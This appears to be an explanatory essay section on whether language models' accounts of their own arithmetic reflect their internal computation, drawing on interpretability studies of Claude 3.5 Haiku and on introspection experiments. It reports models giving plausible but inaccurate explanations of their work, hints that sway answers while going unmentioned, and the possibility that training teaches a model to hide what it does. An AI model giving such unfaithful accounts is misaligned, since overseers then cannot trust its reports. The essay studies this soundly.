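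The best time to ask people how they added is immediately after each sum. They can lose what is in short-term memory within seconds if they turn to another task, and Ericsson and Simon estimate that each new long-term memory takes eight to ten seconds to form. By the end of a session, someone who has solved a hundred similar sums may confuse them or describe a general method instead. The delay doesn't always matter, since Logie describes research in which reports at the end of a session were similar overall to those given after each trial. But this overall similarity doesn't show that people could still remember what they had done on a particular sum.

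The question should also hint at the answer as little as possible. A person asked "Did you carry a 1?" can guess which answer the researcher has in mind and say yes without remembering anything. If the researcher asks only what they remember and they reply, "I had 15, so I put 1 with the tens", the report is much better evidence.

A fixed list of methods can also influence what people report, though not always by much. In *Symbolic Number Ordering and its Underlying Strategies Examined Through Self-Reports*, Dubinkina, Sella and Reynvoet (2021) asked students to judge whether three digits were in order. Sixteen students described their methods in their own words, and another 61 chose from four options. Both groups reported recall most often for familiar sequences such as 1-2-3, where the figures were 71% with the list and 61% without it. The students with the list reported more recall for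 all six types of sequence, but they also had instructions to answer quickly, so the list may not have caused the difference.

Researchers can check a report against behaviour the person probably didn't plan. Suppose two adults solve 45 + 39, and one reports adding the columns while the other reports adding 40 and taking away 1. The first should usually be slower on this sum than on 45 + 34, which needs no carry, and may forget the carry and answer 74. The second should be more likely to answer 85, by forgetting to take away the 1, or 86, by adding it instead.

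## Does a model's account of its addition describe what it did?

When adults explain how they added, they may be remembering what they did or naming the method they learned at school. Psychologists can rarely tell which, because they can't record a person's thinking in enough detail to compare it with the explanation. With a language model, researchers can trace at least part of the calculation and compare it with the model's explanation.

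Lindsey and colleagues did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answered 36 + 59 in one word and then wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Their first graph of this sum came from the bare prompt "calc: 36+59=", and Haiku might have added differently in a conversation, so they also traced how it produced the 95 there. They found the same features for the two numbers, the lookup tables and the total. This rules out that Haiku switches to the column method when a person asks it a question, which was the simplest way its account could have been accurate.

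Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying, but it learned to add as training adjusted its internal numbers until it predicted totals well. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says more cautiously that this "may" be the reason. The idea is plausible because a model can predict the next words of a textbook explanation equally well however it adds, so learning to predict text doesn't directly make its explanations match its method.

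### One sum and one reply

The evidence is a single exchange about a single sum. Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies existence proofs and say that the limits of their tools make the cases a biased sample. They traced how Haiku reached the answer, 95, but not why it then wrote that it had carried the 1, so their account of where the explanation came from is still a hypothesis.

The question was also ambiguous. A teacher who asks "How did you get that?" often wants to see that the answer is right, and column working is a good way to show it. Haiku's reply contains no mistakes as a justification, but it is a poor description of what happened inside the model.

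| What Haiku wrote | As arithmetic | What the graph contained |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15 | Correct | A feature for "6 plus 9" that leads to totals ending in 5 |
| Carried the 1 | Correct | No separate carry in either main route |
| 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Correct | An estimate near 92, from the rough sizes of 36 and 59 |

The first line comes close to describing the process, but the other two don't. The part of Haiku's activity that the graph doesn't explain could still include a carry.

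*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes this reply among explanations that are "lossy, not false", because it leaves out the lookup tables. That seems too generous, since the reply also includes a step that, if the graph is right, never took place. The paper also discusses the reply alongside working that models write before they answer, but Haiku gave its explanation after it had written 95, so the explanation could not affect the result.

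Haiku's textbook explanation might be more accurate if another model gave it. Baeumel and colleagues found separate sets of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds in several open models, though they did not find the carry. Such a model would probably give the same explanation, and it would be more accurate only by luck.

No one seems to have published a study that puts Haiku's question to several models after thousands of sums, though it would be easy to do. *SenseMath* (2026) comes fairly close. It asked models whether arithmetic problems suited a shortcut, and included control problems that did not. GPT-4o-mini said yes to every problem, and Qwen3-8B said yes to 98% of the suitable problems and all of the controls. According to the study, this is because a model can always construct a plausible story about a shortcut. Most models were 91–100% accurate at judging whether a written solution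 had used one. Their evident ability to recognize a written method doesn't help them recognize one they never wrote down.

### What a true report would have to depend on

A description that happens to be correct may still be a guess. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses four conditions from the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey for deciding whether a model is really reporting on its internal state:

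1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so that changing the state changes the report.
3. The model does not infer it from text that it has already written.
4. It comes from an internal representation of the state, and is not just a direct translation of the state into words.

Haiku's reply fails the first condition if the graph is right. Nothing in the reply shows that it meets the third either, since anyone who learned addition at school could have written it after seeing 36, 59 and 95. A reply that mentioned an estimate of about 92 would give some evidence of meeting the third condition, because that number appears nowhere in the conversation.

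The fourth condition is the hardest to test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes a hypothetical rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a network's activity exceeds some threshold. Such a rule could be right almost every time without monitoring anything as its own state. This matters less to someone who only wants to know how a model added, because a reliable report of the 92 would be useful even if it were a direct translation.

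Researchers also disagree about how much the third condition should exclude. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) do not count a model's account of its creative writing as introspection, but they do count a model's correct inference of its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Song and colleagues objected that a causal link between the setting and the report is not enough. In their view, the model must have access to itself that others lack. They would test whether its reports are more reliable than anything a third party could produce with no more computation. Nisbett and Wilson proposed much the same test for people, comparing their reports with outsiders' guesses.

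A model could in principle describe its addition accurately. As the model reads and writes, each layer stores some of its results for every token in the key-value cache, and attention at later tokens uses them. *Latent Introspection* (2026) points out that this makes earlier internal activity directly available to later computation. It is still unknown whether Haiku used any of that activity when it explained its addition.

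### How to show that an explanation uses the computation

In *What Would Falsify It?* (September 2026), Arshia Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard of evidence for this question. Eftekharizadeh argues that four claims are easy to confuse: that information is present in a model, that certain components seem responsible for an effect, that changing those components changes the output, and that the model uses the information. Each of the usual kinds of evidence has an alternative explanation, so each needs its own control.

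Eftekharizadeh tested this with multiple-choice questions that began by saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this hint made three small Qwen and Llama models 64–68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked to explain their choice, three of the four models tested gave the expert's opinion as the reason in at most 1.8% of their explanations, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

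A hint can influence a model's explanation without appearing in it, so these figures alone don't show that the hint had no effect on the explanation. To test whether it did, Eftekharizadeh examined the models' internals and compared each result with a control.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the hint | Innocent explanation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They matter for writing any text | Other components of equal general importance |
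| Activity copied from the answering stage changes the explanation | Any foreign activity would change it | Activity copied from a run with a different hint |
| A direction in the activations predicts the hint | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled hints |

The relevant measure is the difference between the two effects:

specific effect = effect of the real change − effect of the control

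The third and most important control used a direction in the activations fitted to shuffled hints, which carried no information about the real ones. In one model, altering this direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect of altering the direction fitted to the real hints. The real-hint direction predicted the hint almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and altering it had a larger effect than altering a random direction with similar geometry.

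None of the tests on the three main models gave sufficient evidence that the explanation used the hint. The fourth model passed one test, but the result is hard to interpret because the real change and the control altered its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the hint is "not established", because the explanation might use it through a path that the tests missed.

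The same approach would work for addition. Researchers could leave 36, 59 and 95 in the conversation, change the stored activity that represents the rough total from near 92 to near 62, and then have the model explain how it got its answer. Suppose this change made the model 12 percentage points more likely to mention a number around 60, and an equally large change with no information about totals made it 9 points more likely. Only 3 points of the effect would then be specific to the estimate. If the model kept describing the column method after both changes, there would be no evidence that its explanation depended on the estimate.

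### What models can report without special training

Because it is hard to find out what a model did, most recent experiments make a known change to the model and test whether it can report the change. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) introduced the best-known version, in which researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a model's activity. Claude models sometimes detected the change and named the concept.

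Singh and colleagues doubt that this shows awareness of an internal change. They added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model toward a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as tampering, even when they were instructed to distinguish tampering from the effect of the prompt. The models seem to have detected something unusual but not its source.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters to report whether their computation had changed. In some trials it had not. Their reports scored about 0.5007 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, so the information was present. A model trained specifically for the task scored close to 1. Qwen2.5 7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence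 was lower when its computation had changed.

These were artificial disturbances, and a model might be better at reporting results that it normally uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives some evidence for this. The researchers looked for the activity pattern that, on average, makes Claude more likely to write a given word later. They then asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting. The pattern for "nine" appeared, followed in later layers by the pattern for "seven". In another test, Claude silently chose a sport. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", Claude named rugby.

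The method selects patterns that can lead to words, so we would expect Claude to be able to put them into words. The swap is stronger evidence because it shows that the report changes with the internal state. But these patterns account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes the rest as a much larger volume of processing that the model can't report.

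No published test shows which side of this line the steps of 36 + 59 fall on. The 9 in 3² − 2 is a definite intermediate result that a later step uses. "Something near 92" is vaguer, and the method could easily miss it because it detects only concepts that match a single token. If Claude can report some of its silent arithmetic, it seems most likely to do so on problems with several distinct steps.

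### Training models to explain themselves

Ordinary training gives a model no examples of correct descriptions of its own processing, but researchers can supply them. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability methods to produce the right answers to three kinds of question, and then trained models to give those answers:

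- What kind of text activates a particular feature inside the model?
- If we replace some internal activity with activity from another prompt, how will the output change?
- If we remove a hint from a multiple-choice question, how will the answer change?

The study also trained other models to answer the same questions about the same target, to test whether models have an advantage in explaining themselves. The table shows how often the explanations of Qwen3-8B were exactly right for the second and third kinds of question.

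| Model explaining Qwen3-8B | Replacing internal activity | Removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made by far the largest difference. Before training, the model predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that it would in about half. After training, Qwen was also better than Llama at explaining Qwen's behavior.

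The results for features make this advantage look less like self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B's descriptions of its own features scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for Qwen's descriptions of them. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 when it started with a better way of converting the smaller model's activity into its own format. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0, which was not significantly different from Llama 3.1 8B's own score. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains another well when their activations are similar, which would explain why a model does well on its own features and why a closely related model can do just as well.

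Self-explanation needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71–89% of its final scores, depending on the measure, while Qwen reached 24–66%.

In the first two of these tasks, the researchers inserted the internal activity into the question, so the model only had to interpret it, whereas Haiku would have had to find the relevant activity from its own earlier calculation. The trained explainer is also a modified copy of the model it describes, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is self-explanation only in a loose sense.

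Researchers could apply the method to addition by training a model on traced sums, but the model might just learn a new explanation and give it for every sum. A model could learn the two-route account from the text of the 2025 papers on Haiku, and would then describe a rough estimate and an exact last digit whether or not it had used them. A good test would therefore include sums for which the researchers had blocked one of the routes, to see whether the explanation changed to match.

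### Parallel computation and sequential text

Even a well-trained model might be unable to describe everything it did. Barez and colleagues argue that a transformer does many things at once, while an explanation in words presents one step after another. For 24 ÷ 3, a model might simultaneously recall the answer, recognize the numbers from the multiplication table for 8, and calculate the quotient. They cite work by Subhabrata Dutta and colleagues, who found several parallel paths in Llama 2 7B as it reasoned step by step. They conclude that a single narrative can capture at most one of the paths that lead to an answer.

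That conclusion is too strong, because a sentence can describe parallel processes even though its words come in sequence. For example, "I estimated the total at about 92 and separately worked out that it ends in 5, so it had to be 95" describes two processes that run in parallel. Barez and colleagues themselves say that a faithful explanation can leave out much of the internal computation, as long as it includes the causes that matter and correctly describes how they are related.

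The way a model adds determines whether such a summary exists. The two-route account fits in one sentence and predicts how the answer should change if researchers block one route. If a model instead relies on hundreds of weak rules, it could truthfully write that many patterns together favoured 95, but this would tell the reader almost nothing about which sums the model is likely to get wrong.

Backup routes make a short explanation harder to test. If a model can find √144 both by recalling that 12 × 12 = 144 and by some other route, a description of the first route may be true even though blocking that route leaves the answer unchanged. The description would have to mention both routes to predict this. The network's parallel structure is therefore a good reason to expect explanations to be incomplete, but it doesn't explain why Haiku's explanation included a carry.

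### How this compares with people

People also say they used the taught method when they did something else. The closest parallel to Haiku is probably the German second graders who solved 18 + 5 − 5 too quickly to have calculated, but said they had added and subtracted. Both explanations would justify the answer, and an outsider could have guessed them.

The comparison fails for someone who adds 36 and 59 in columns. That person has to keep the 5 and the carried 1 in mind while adding the tens, and according to Ericsson and Simon, people can report such things if asked immediately. Haiku answered in a single word, without writing down a 15 or a carry that it could reread. A fairer comparison is with an adult who answers instantly and may be able to report only how quickly the answer came.

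The model does have some memory of the calculation in its cache, which may preserve more detail about the previous few seconds than a person's short-term memory does. People hold only a few items, but these are mostly results they can put into words. A model stores a great deal, but the experiments so far suggest that little of it appears in its explanations.

A child who learns column addition at school usually learns to do it and to describe it in the same lessons, so the description fits the method from the start. Haiku learned the two separately. The children who found the shortcut for themselves had also learned to use it without being taught to describe it, but most could describe it within a few more problems. Haiku's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so answering more sums would not give it a lasting ability to describe its method.

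Barez and colleagues argue that it is fair to demand more accurate explanations from models than from people, because training can, deliberately or not, teach a model to hide what it is doing, and because researchers may examine a model's activations in ways that would be unacceptable with a person's thoughts.
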